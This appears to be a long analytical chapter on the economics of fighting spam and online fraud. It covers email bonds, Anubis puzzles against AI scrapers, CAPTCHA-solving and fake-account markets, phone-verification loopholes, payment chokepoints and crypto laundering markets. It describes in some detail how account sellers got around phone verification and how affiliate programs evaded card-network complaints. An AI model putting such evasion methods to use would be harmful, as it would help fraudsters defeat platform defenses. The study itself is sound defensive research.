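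The expected cost of a message is the size of the bond times the chance that the recipient keeps it. With a five-cent bond, a sender pays a twentieth of a cent per message on average if one stranger in a hundred resents the mail and keeps the money. A spammer whose recipients all keep the money pays $50,000 per million messages. Even if only one recipient in a thousand claimed the bond, he would pay $50 per million, more than twelve times what Storm's pharmacy messages earned. The bond also makes use of the sender's confidence that the recipient will want the message, which a filter can't observe. It works less well if recipients keep the money even when they welcome the message, because honest strangers then stop writing.

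Rao and Reiley objected that bonds would give criminals a new reason to hijack accounts. A thief could use a victim's account to send messages to addresses he controls, then keep the bonds at the victim's expense. At $0.05 a message, 10,000 messages would earn him $500. A hijacked machine could thus become worth thousands of times its old price.

Greenberg and Cheriton's *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* (2005) had described a system that would limit this kind of theft. The sender pays nothing in advance. If the recipient complains, the sender's internet provider pays the recipient's provider a $0.10 penalty and can recover the money from the sender. A thief who complains about messages to himself earns nothing unless he also controls a provider. In their example, a customer can send 100 emails a week and loses his account after ten complaints, so they put the most he could owe at $20.90,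 less than his monthly internet bill. The weekly limit is rather low. By Laurie and Clayton's estimate, the average computer would reach it in less than two days, although most people sent far fewer emails than the average.

### The price of text messages

Text messaging offers a real-world comparison because phone companies charged for messages from the start. Around 2010, spam made up less than 1% of text messages in the United States, where a message cost about $0.10. In China, where messages cost far less, the reported share was 30%. At $0.10 per message, a spammer with a $50 margin on each sale would need one sale per 500 messages to break even, a rate that hardly any spam achieves.

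The comparison is consistent with the theory, but the two countries differed in more than price. Many Americans had unlimited texting plans, so they could send another message for free, yet they received less spam than people in China. American law restricted sending automated texts to people without their consent. Many Americans also paid for the texts they received, which gave them a reason to complain and their phone companies a reason to act. The two spam rates may also measure different things. A better test would follow one country as its prices changed while its laws and filters stayed the same.

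### Puzzles for web scrapers

Websites have revived proof of work to defend themselves against scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before showing the page. Back had described a similar version for servers in 2002, in which the server sets the puzzle itself so that nobody can prepare answers in advance, and can make it harder when traffic is heavy.

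In 2025, Anubis's usual puzzle took about 65,000 tries to solve, and solving it gave a browser access to a website for a week. That August, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated that a small cloud server could make about 2 million tries a second. He calculated that it could get a week's access to all of the estimated 11,500 websites using Anubis in about six minutes, for practically nothing. If the server costs one cent an hour, a million of these passes cost about nine cents.

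Anubis nevertheless stopped many scrapers at first. The GNOME project, which develops a desktop for Linux, reported in March 2025 that only about 3% of some 81,000 requests had passed the puzzle in two and a half hours. The puzzle required so little computation that the work itself can hardly explain this. More likely, the scrapers were simple programs that downloaded pages without running the code in them, so they never attempted the puzzle. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts software projects, reported that AI scrapers could now solve it. Some operators, then, chose to do the extra computation. Neither report gives the number of others who left for good.

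The main burden Anubis put on scrapers was the programming needed to solve its puzzle, and perhaps the extra cost of running a full browser. An operator has to do the programming only once to get into every website that uses the same puzzle. Website owners could make the puzzle harder, but they would run into the difficulty that Laurie and Clayton found in email. If computing costs one cent an hour, charging a scraper even a hundredth of a cent takes 36 seconds of computing, and a person with an old phone would have to wait much longer to read the same page.

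## The price of accounts, phone numbers and sender reputation

Losing an account does little harm to a spammer who can open another one right away. Email providers and social networks therefore make new accounts harder to get by asking newcomers to solve a CAPTCHA, confirm an email address or type in a code sent by text message. Honest users pass these checks once and may keep the account for years, but a spammer has to pass them again each time the provider blocks him.

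Let P be what a new identity costs the spammer, whether it is an account, a phone number or a web domain. Let L be the number of messages he can send from it before the provider blocks it. Then:

identity cost per message = P / L

The price of an account adds to the cost of sending, c. An account that costs $0.04 and sends 1,000 messages adds $40 per million messages, ten times the $4 per million that Storm's pharmacy spam earned. At Storm's rate, the spammer would have to send 10,000 messages from each account to recover its price.

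Doubling P and halving L both double the result, but halving L raises the spammer's total cost more if he also spends money setting up each account. If setup costs $0.02 per account, a million messages cost him $60. Doubling the account's price raises this to $100, while blocking him after 500 messages raises it to $120, because he has to set up twice as many accounts. A higher price also burdens every new user, whereas faster blocking burdens only the honest users whom the provider blocks by mistake. The provider will make more of those mistakes if it has to decide on half the evidence. Many providers avoid this problem by limiting how much a new account can send, which reduces L without requiring them to identify the spammer sooner.

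### What a CAPTCHA costs

A spammer's program can send a CAPTCHA to a person who solves it for money. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade as customers and as workers. Over about five months they sent CAPTCHAs from 26 sources to eight solving services. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most services got 86% to 89% of their answers right. When the researchers signed up as workers, they paid the same service to solve the puzzles they received, so that its usual workers did the job.

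In 2007, people paid to solve CAPTCHAs could earn as much as $10 per thousand. Their pay fell to about $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 or less in 2010, as employers shifted hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers paid more, commonly $1 to $2 per thousand in 2010. To find out where the workers were, Motoyama and colleagues used images in 14 languages to ask them for the current time. Of the usable answers, 78% matched China's time zone.

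Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. That is true if a CAPTCHA is meant to keep programs out altogether, but Motoyama and colleagues argued that it should count as a success whenever an attacker earns less than it costs to solve. That may be enough to protect an obscure blog. Using Storm's sales before the affiliate program took its share, they calculated that at $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a spammer recovers the cost of opening a webmail account after about 100 messages. Counting only the spammer's share, $4 per million messages, raises the figure to 250. But spam sent from webmail accounts gets past filters more often, and spammers could charge over 100 times as much to send it, so a handful of messages might be enough.

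A provider can also use this calculation to time its more expensive checks. Motoyama and colleagues recommended using only CAPTCHAs until the spammer is about to break even on an account, then adding a stronger check, such as a text-message code. Before that point the spammer is losing money anyway, and most honest users never see the second check. Google was already asking for phone numbers when someone opened several accounts from the same internet address. Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to buy at any price for a while.

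A CAPTCHA costs honest users far more than it costs spammers. If a person takes ten seconds to solve one and an hour of their time is worth $25, as in Rao and Reiley's estimate, each CAPTCHA costs them 7 cents. A spammer pays a tenth of a cent to have one solved. CAPTCHAs are worth using only because honest users open so few accounts.

### When software solves the puzzle

Motoyama and colleagues thought that human solvers were cheaper than software. The owner of one solving service, who had tried software, called it "a big waste of time". A programmer might charge $10,000 for software that solved a new type of CAPTCHA 30% of the time. Human solvers cost $0.50 per thousand answers, so the software would pay for itself only after 20 million correct answers, and websites could change their puzzles long before then.

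Image-recognition models have since weakened this defense. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that one such model could get past the picture puzzles of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 every time after some extra training. If adapting a model to a new puzzle costs an attacker $100 instead of $10,000, the attacker recovers that money after 200,000 correct answers, so changing the puzzle hurts the attacker much less.

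The price of solving CAPTCHAs has changed little. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) put the price of human solvers at $0.70 to $1 per thousand. In 2024 and 2025, services that used software advertised roughly $0.50 to $3 per thousand, depending on the puzzle. One likely reason prices haven't fallen is that newer CAPTCHAs also examine the visitor's browser and internet address, so a solving service has to imitate those as well. A CAPTCHA still costs a spammer some money, but it no longer shows that a human was present.

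### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

Many spammers buy finished accounts from specialists who handle the CAPTCHAs and other checks. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ranged from $0.01 to $0.20 per account, with a median of $0.04. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day.

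The sellers could get around each of Twitter's checks, but some of the workarounds cost them money. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without one. Part of the difference was the price of the email accounts. Hotmail addresses, for example, sold for as little as $4 per thousand. CAPTCHAs mostly slowed the sellers down. When Twitter required one, 92% of their attempts to register failed, but they kept trying until they had thousands of accounts. The larger sellers avoided limits on registrations from a single internet address by using tens of thousands of addresses, many probably belonging to hijacked computers.

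Sellers also kept accounts in stock, for a median of 31 days and in one case for nearly a year. Buyers valued older accounts because Twitter needed stronger evidence of abuse before disabling them. An account's age could therefore increase L, even if the account had done nothing to earn trust. Twitter had little chance of catching these accounts before they sent spam, and it suspended only 8% of the unused ones the researchers bought.

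Thomas and his co-authors then looked for signs of automatic registration. The sellers' programs chose names in recognizable patterns, filled in the sign-up form at unusual speeds and skipped steps that people normally take. The researchers used these signs to identify several million accounts, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of those that the 27 sellers had registered. The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. Of a further 6,879 ordered two weeks later, 54% were suspended. By then the sellers had started registering new accounts to replace the ones they had lost.

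Asking prices barely moved. But a buyer who pays $0.04 per account pays $0.40 for each working one if 90% are dead, and about $0.09 if 54% are dead. Some sellers promised to replace dead accounts, so they bore part of the loss. A defender looking only at the advertised price would have concluded that the suspension had done nothing.

### Phone numbers for the price of a CAPTCHA

Asking for a phone number raised the price of an account much more. Facebook accounts without phone verification cost about $0.10 in the 2013 study, while verified ones cost $0.45 to $1.50. In *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues examined how sellers obtained phone-verified Google accounts. They bought 4,695 of them over ten months and studied another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. The slides for their talk, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*,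 list prices of $85 to $500 per thousand. All of the first 2,217 accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

During the study, prices at the cheaper end of the market fell by 30% to 40%. Sellers had found free phone numbers on the internet, and used them as follows:

1. They solved one CAPTCHA to get a number from a free texting service.
2. They used this number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service.
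3. They registered five Google accounts with each of the five numbers.

Solving one CAPTCHA was enough to phone-verify 25 accounts. Human solvers charged $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, so the phone check cost about 0.003 cents per account. The usual alternative was a SIM card, which cost $0.14 to $0.42 in bulk, or about 3 to 8 cents per account if each card verified five. Between October and January, accounts made with free numbers were 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

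In January, Google blocked internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA, and allowed only one account per number from other known internet phone services. It applied the same limit to some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, but could not reject their customers outright because well over 90% of the accounts verified through the most abused of them were legitimate. Prices then returned to their earlier level. Because prices fell while the loophole was in use and recovered after Google closed it, the loophole is a more likely cause of the drop than a general change in demand.

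The sellers adapted and stayed in business. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the phone company that supplied most of the free ones, down from 80%. Some sellers had found internet phone services that Google did not yet recognize, and many used each number for as many accounts as Google allowed.

Free numbers are also still available. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) counted 17,141 of them on 29 websites that show incoming text messages to anyone. Platforms can find these numbers on the websites and block them. Blocking is harder when a seller controls ordinary mobile numbers that nobody has published. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* warned that such sellers have so many numbers that lists of abused numbers and checks for internet phone services are no longer enough.

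### What the market price can show

Thomas and his co-authors recommended that providers watch the market price of their accounts to test their own defenses. Competition pushes sellers towards the cheapest way of making an account, so a sudden fall in price may reveal a loophole that the provider has not yet found. The signal can be weak, though. Free phone numbers removed almost the whole cost of phone verification, yet prices fell by no more than 40%, perhaps because sellers had other costs or kept part of the saving.

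The price also depends on demand. Accounts on an unpopular platform may be cheap because few people want them, and prices may rise because buyers are in a hurry. Attackers who make their own accounts don't appear in the market. Even an accurate price gives only P, and an account that costs ten times as much is no more expensive per message if it lasts ten times as long.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge maintain the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of the text-message verification codes needed to open fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which introduced the index, covered 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic, and selected five from the top ten, mainly because those five published their prices and stock.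 A program collects these figures, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the following averages for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
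| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify and Grindr | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring buyers to show photo ID. Platforms have limited control over the price because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of them. A seller can recover the card's cost by selling verifications for popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, then sell verifications for the rest at almost any price.

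As with the Twitter accounts, the listed price doesn't account for failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. At equal prices, a verified account would cost over four times as much with the first seller. The difference came largely from the type of number. Sellers can rent virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand, but many platforms recognize and reject them. Numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

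The researchers also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that influence campaigns increased demand. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign needs local numbers to look convincing, whereas it can use Facebook accounts from any country. This explanation fits the pattern, but the index records only prices and stock, so it can't confirm who was buying. The increase would hardly deter a political campaign, since 1,000 WhatsApp accounts would cost only about $150 more.

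Governments can affect the supply of phone numbers more directly than platforms can. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used to produce these verifications. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

### Making email senders use their own names

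Email has a problem that phone checks don't solve, because a sender can put someone else's address in the "From" line. A spammer who forges a bank's address uses the bank's reputation for nothing, so his P is zero. Three technical standards make this harder:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, which the recipient's server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
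- DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails.

A spammer can buy a domain and set up all three, so they don't show that a sender is honest. But they let the provider link complaints to that domain and block it, and the spammer then has to buy another.

For years these standards were largely voluntary. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders, which Google defines as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Marketing emails also need a one-click way to unsubscribe, and senders must keep the share of messages users report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules in May 2025 for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

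Honest senders do much of the initial work. A company has to find every service that sends mail in its name, from its payroll software to its newsletter, and set each one up correctly. After that, authentication costs almost nothing per message. The complaint limit is a continuing burden on companies that write to people who don't want to hear from them, even if their mail is legal.

A spammer can avoid the bulk-sender rules by spreading his mail across more domains. If he sends 4,900 messages a day from each, he needs 21 domains to send 100,000 a day. A $10 domain that lasts a month at this rate adds $68 per million messages, far more than Storm's pharmacy spam earned per million. He also has to spend time on each domain, because providers distrust new ones and reputable senders usually increase their volume over several weeks. The rules alone don't fully protect a bank from forgers who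 pose as it, because they accept a DMARC setting that asks other providers to take no action against forged mail. The bank has to choose a stricter setting.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. This figure shows that senders complied with the authentication rules, but it doesn't measure spam. The reduction includes mail from honest companies that corrected their settings and from spammers who now send the same advertisements from their own domains. A better test would be whether users receive less unwanted mail, or whether spammers pay more for each message that reaches an inbox. Spammers can still get around the rules by hijacking the account of an honest sender, whose mail passes every check and whose good reputation took years to build.

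## Cutting off payment

A spammer whose message reaches an inbox still has to collect money from the person who reads it. Selling pills or copied software takes a domain, a web server, a shop, a bank and a supplier, and the campaign earns nothing if one of them is missing. Defenders can therefore attack the business behind the messages if they find a part it can't quickly replace.

### From click to delivery

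Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced the services behind each spam sale, which they call the spam value chain. One of their examples began on 27 October 2010, when the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra:

1. The email linked to a domain that someone had registered with a Russian company nine days earlier.
2. A name server in China, which translates domains into numerical addresses, told the buyer's browser where to find the site.
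3. A web server in Brazil supplied the pages of a shop called Pharmacy Express.
4. At checkout, the shop sent the buyer to a payment page on a server in Turkey.
5. The buyer's bank paid Azerigazbank, the bank in Azerbaijan that took card payments for the shop.
6. Ten days later, the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

The spammer did very little of this himself. Pharmacy Express belonged to Mailien, a Russian affiliate program. Such programs design the shops, take the payments, arrange delivery and answer customers' questions. The spammer brings in visitors for a commission, and he can start without knowing a banker or a drug supplier.

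This division of labour makes spammers easy to replace, but it also makes many of them depend on the same bank account. When the researchers bought from different sites in one program, the payments nearly always went to the same bank. Closing that account stops the income of every spammer who works for the program.

### Three banks

To find out how many banks the trade used, Levchenko and colleagues collected 968.9 million links from spam between August and October 2010. Most came from seven outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and the rest came from spam-sending malware the researchers ran on their own machines. Their software visited nearly 15 million of the links, which covered the domains used in 98% of the total. It grouped pages with similar text, and the researchers matched the groups to 45 affiliate programs that sold medicines, counterfeit software or imitation luxury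 goods.

They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The company that issued the cards could tell them which bank had requested each payment. Banks authorized 76 of the orders, and 56 payments went through. The researchers bought only herbal and non-prescription medicines, imitation goods, and software for which they already had a licence. No program received more than $277 from them.

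Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized orders. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This figure measures advertising rather than sales, and it assumes that every site in a program used the same bank. It also reflects the concentration of the trade in three programs, RX-Promotion, Mailien and GlavMed, which accounted for 59% of the spam and all used Azerigazbank. These programs could change each bank's share just by moving their accounts, and in January 2011 they moved them to another bank in Azerbaijan.

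### What each link costs to replace

Levchenko and colleagues judged an intervention by its cost to the business:

damage = replacement cost + income lost until the replacement works

A supplier with a large market share isn't a chokepoint if its customers can easily switch to another. The table compares three links in the chain, using prices from around 2010.

| Link | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | Replacement |
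|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 per domain in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines | Half a cent to 20 cents per hijacked machine, on demand |
| Bank | Over 60% | The few banks that knowingly accept such merchants | Setup fees and a wait of days or weeks |

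The researchers also found 13 suppliers of goods, but no sign that suppliers were scarce. Banks were scarce because only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western buyers, and few of their member banks wanted customers of this kind. A bank also has to investigate a new merchant before opening an account. Some middlemen offered quicker access through their own accounts, but the researchers found none who could provide it in less than five days.

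Besides the wait, merchants risk losing revenue that their bank has held back. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explained in *Priceless* that banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demand refunds. A merchant accused of a crime can lose all of this money.

A hypothetical program sells $20,000 worth of pills a day. If a registrar suspends one of its domains, the program can buy another for about a dollar. If its bank closes its account and opening a new one takes ten days, it loses $200,000 in sales, and the old bank may keep another $180,000 to $360,000. The program doesn't have to pay commissions or buy pills for the sales it misses, but it still loses hundreds of thousands of dollars. A defender can find the account by placing one small order.

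Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programs stayed with their banks, and several of those that moved chose another bank from the original group. The only new bank was the one in Azerbaijan that RX-Promotion, Mailien and GlavMed had moved to, which suggests that the programs had few other banks to choose from.

The researchers proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain online payments to blacklisted banks. Test purchases could be used to update the blacklist faster than the programs could open new accounts. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way, but the researchers expected political resistance to the proposal.

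### Complaints to the card networks

Companies whose products the programs were counterfeiting also ordered those products from spam-advertised shops and reported the sales to Visa or Mastercard. The card network would then identify the shop's bank and tell it to act or risk a fine. In June 2011 Visa strengthened this threat by raising its fines and classifying online pharmacies as high-risk merchants.

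McCoy and colleagues were already placing test orders. Over about two years they tried to buy from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs, and 429 of their 676 attempts succeeded. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programs, so they could see what happened to the accounts afterwards. In all but a handful of cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. By contrast, one pharmacy program had used the same account in Latvia for more than a year.

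The next table shows what happened when the researchers ordered again from a program after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Next order | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
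| No further order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints evidently forced programs to change banks. McCoy and colleagues estimated that a program could lose over $1 million in held-back revenue when it switched. But the table doesn't show that complaints stopped pharmacies from taking cards, since their orders failed permanently slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Software orders failed permanently about twice as often after a complaint, but with only 16 accounts, the difference could be due to chance. Some orders may also have failed because the shop suspected a test buyer.

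The software sellers' own words are better evidence that they were in trouble. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era", wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, someone wrote that all such programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues don't say how many did, and at least two kept their accounts. A Latvian bank used by several programs also collapsed around then in an unrelated scandal, so the complaints weren't the only cause of the sellers' trouble.

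A large software company complained about every program selling software that it could find, and then about each new account those programs opened. A bank that accepted one of them could therefore expect complaints almost immediately. Complaints against pharmacy programs were less thorough, and those programs had more money and experience to help them recover. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy program, lost two accounts after complaints in November 2011 and opened two more at the same banks. When it lost those after further complaints, it moved to two Chinese banks.

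### How the surviving programs adapted

Some programs prepared for closures by keeping several accounts. 33Drugs had accounts at up to four banks and could send customers' payments through any that still worked, while Mailien used one account at a time and couldn't take orders while it was switching. Keeping several accounts makes a sudden interruption less likely, but the program has to pay for accounts it may not need.

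Other programs hid what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of goods. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments had the right code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One program that sold software took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Hiding adds another risk, because banks close such accounts as soon as they notice the deception, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

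Programs also tried to keep out test buyers, who must identify a bank before they can report it. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers before accepting an order. Some asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription, and some refused cards from issuers that investigators had used. These checks also put off real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders went through after his program began asking for photo identification. The threat of test purchases can therefore reduce the trade's income even when no bank account is closed.

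Two programs that sold software took a simpler approach and stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints. The company got what it wanted, but the programs went on selling other companies' software. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil, hoping to avoid trademark complaints. They probably lost customers who didn't recognize the name.

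### Paying without a merchant account

Pharmacy and software programs that lost their card accounts tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues reported that PayPal and Bitcoin had not worked for the software sellers. Someone who wants cheap pills can usually find a competitor that accepts cards, and may not bother to learn an unfamiliar way to pay.

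A scammer has less need to make payment convenient because his victim isn't shopping around. He can tell a victim who believes she owes taxes to buy gift cards and read him the codes, or teach one who believes she is making a profitable investment to buy cryptocurrency. Neither method requires a merchant account, so the threat of closing one has no effect on him.

*Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (2025) describes a version of this trick that Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency warned about in February 2025. A fake online shop tells a customer that her order is out of stock and sends her a payment app code that supposedly gives her a refund but instead makes her send money to the scammer. The agency counted about 5,500 cases and losses of over 680 million yen, or roughly 124,000 yen per case.

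Criminals also still use card payments. In November 2025 Eurojust (2025), the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced 18 arrests over a scheme that had allegedly charged people for fake subscriptions to dating, pornography and streaming sites between 2016 and 2021. Losses came to at least €300 million, or roughly €70 for each of the more than 4.3 million cardholders reported by SecurityWeek. The suspects kept monthly charges below €50 to avoid attention and spread the payments over shell companies in Cyprus and Britain.

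They also allegedly had help from inside the payment industry. Those arrested included five executives and compliance officers from four German payment companies, whom prosecutors accuse of selling the fraudsters access to the payment system. A bank is a chokepoint only if it wants to keep criminals out or someone can force it to. Even an honest bank may approve a company without noticing that someone else is making the sales, a problem that *Distance from the Truth* (2026) calls transaction laundering. The arrests came four years after the alleged fraud ended, so they provide little evidence about whether such operations reduce card fraud.

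### The markets that launder the money

A scammer who collects cryptocurrency avoids the banks at first but still has to turn it into money he can spend. Many scammers do this through "guarantee" markets, groups of channels on the messaging service Telegram where criminals advertise to each other. The market holds a buyer's payment until the seller does the work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*, sellers on one of these markets offered money laundering, stolen identity documents, ready-made investment sites and software for changing a face during a video call.

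The markets also require a deposit from sellers. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, describes the deposits at Huione Guarantee, a market run by a Cambodian financial group, in *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services Landscape*. Money launderers typically deposit 20,000 to 70,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar per unit, while sellers of phishing kits and malware deposit a few thousand. A market that wants to replace Huione has to convince launderers that it won't steal their deposits.

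In May 2025 the US Treasury named the Huione Group a major money-laundering concern, and on 13 May Telegram removed the channels of two of these markets, Huione Guarantee and its competitor Xinbi. At first this had little effect on the markets' total intake. Huione Guarantee's daily intake rose from $30 million to $40 million and then returned to $30 million. TRM Labs describes $30 million as half the market's 2024 peak, but intake had already fallen to that level before the ban. Xinbi's intake rose by almost 90%, and a third market, Tudou, took in nearly 70 times as much per day as before. Huione, which had bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024 (The Hacker News, *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace*, 2026), was now sending its sellers there.

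The later effects were larger. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) estimates that Huione Guarantee's volume eventually fell by nearly 100% and Tudou's fell by about 74% before it closed in January 2026. But Xinbi's daily intake nearly doubled between May and December 2025 as it took over their business. Without dollar figures for all three, it isn't clear whether their combined business shrank. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks.

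Huione could get new software cheaply, but the difference between it and Xinbi suggests that a place where buyers and sellers already expected to meet was hard to replace. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that Huione tried to move its users to another messaging app, but few followed. Xinbi returned to Telegram under its old names, where its customers could easily find it. It used the time it had gained to prepare its own messaging app and digital wallet, and more of its users moved to them after Tudou closed.

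On 9 September 2026 the United States acted against the market, the app and the wallet together. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026), in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, announced sanctions on Xinbi and the two companies that developed its software. Telegram banned Xinbi again. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reported that the government had also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets.

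By the Treasury's estimate, Xinbi had processed over $24 billion since about 2022, so the seized money equals only three or four days of average turnover. TRM Labs puts the turnover at more than $36 billion, in which case the seizure would cover even less time. But the seizure would be a larger share of Xinbi's income than of its turnover. If Xinbi kept 1% of $24 billion, it earned $240 million in total, and the seized money would equal more than a fifth of that.

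Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, said soon afterwards that Xinbi appeared to be offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*. Telegram's first ban had also disrupted Xinbi, but it came back and grew. RUSI, a British security think tank, published a commentary warning that dozens of identical markets were ready to replace it.

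The same commentary pointed out that all these markets depend on two companies, Telegram and Tether, which issues USDT. Xinbi had already started to replace Telegram with its own app, but its new wallet still used USDT. Tether can freeze USDT in any wallet, so it may now be closer to a chokepoint than any single market. A freeze takes effect immediately, whereas brand owners' complaints could take a month to close a merchant account. To avoid freezes, launderers and scammers would have to agree on another currency that holds its value and is as easy to exchange for cash.

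## Making search manipulation expensive

An email spammer pays for every message, but a search spammer pays mainly to get a page into the search results. He then collects visitors at little extra cost until the search engine demotes the page or they stop buying. His profit is roughly:

return = daily income × days ranked − set-up cost

Spammers need text that matches what people search for, links that make their pages look important, and domains to host those pages. They can also rent or hijack pages on websites that already rank well.

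Suppose a spammer spends $3,000 on pages that earn $100 a day for 60 days. He takes in $6,000, for a profit of $3,000. A defender can wipe out this profit by halving the daily income, halving the number of days or doubling the set-up cost. But a spammer who loses his rank can often reuse some of what he bought, so reducing the number of days may hurt him less than calculated here.

### What a good rank can earn

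A shop selling imitation Chanel bags gives an idea of the income. Wang, Der and colleagues, in *Search + Seizure*, found that its operators had left their visitor statistics public, which showed 93,509 visits in July and August 2014. They also placed test orders and used the gaps between the order numbers to estimate how many other people had ordered. The result was about one order per 151 visits, or roughly 620 orders in two months, about ten a day.

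According to the same paper, a counterfeit handbag that sells for $250 may cost as little as $20 to make. At that margin, the shop could have earned up to $2,300 a day before shipping, payment fees and marketing. The real figure was probably lower, because such shops assign an order number before the customer pays.

Storm's pharmacy site had one attempted purchase per 376 visits, so the bag shop's visitors were about two and a half times as likely to order. Someone who searches for a cheap designer bag already wants one, whereas most people who receive pharmacy spam are not looking for pills. If a visit to the bag shop was worth as much as $1.50, a spammer could afford to spend quite a lot on the shop's search ranking.

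### The price of a link farm

Spammers can manufacture links by building a link farm, a group of pages that exist to raise the rank of a target page. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) calculated how much a farm adds to the target's PageRank.

PageRank imagines a person who usually follows a random link but sometimes jumps to a random page. A page's score is the chance of finding the person there. Let a be the probability of following a link, usually 0.85, N the number of pages on the web, and k the number of pages in the farm besides the target. If the farm has the best possible structure and no links from outside, the target's score is:

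score = (a × k + 1) / ((1 + a) × N)

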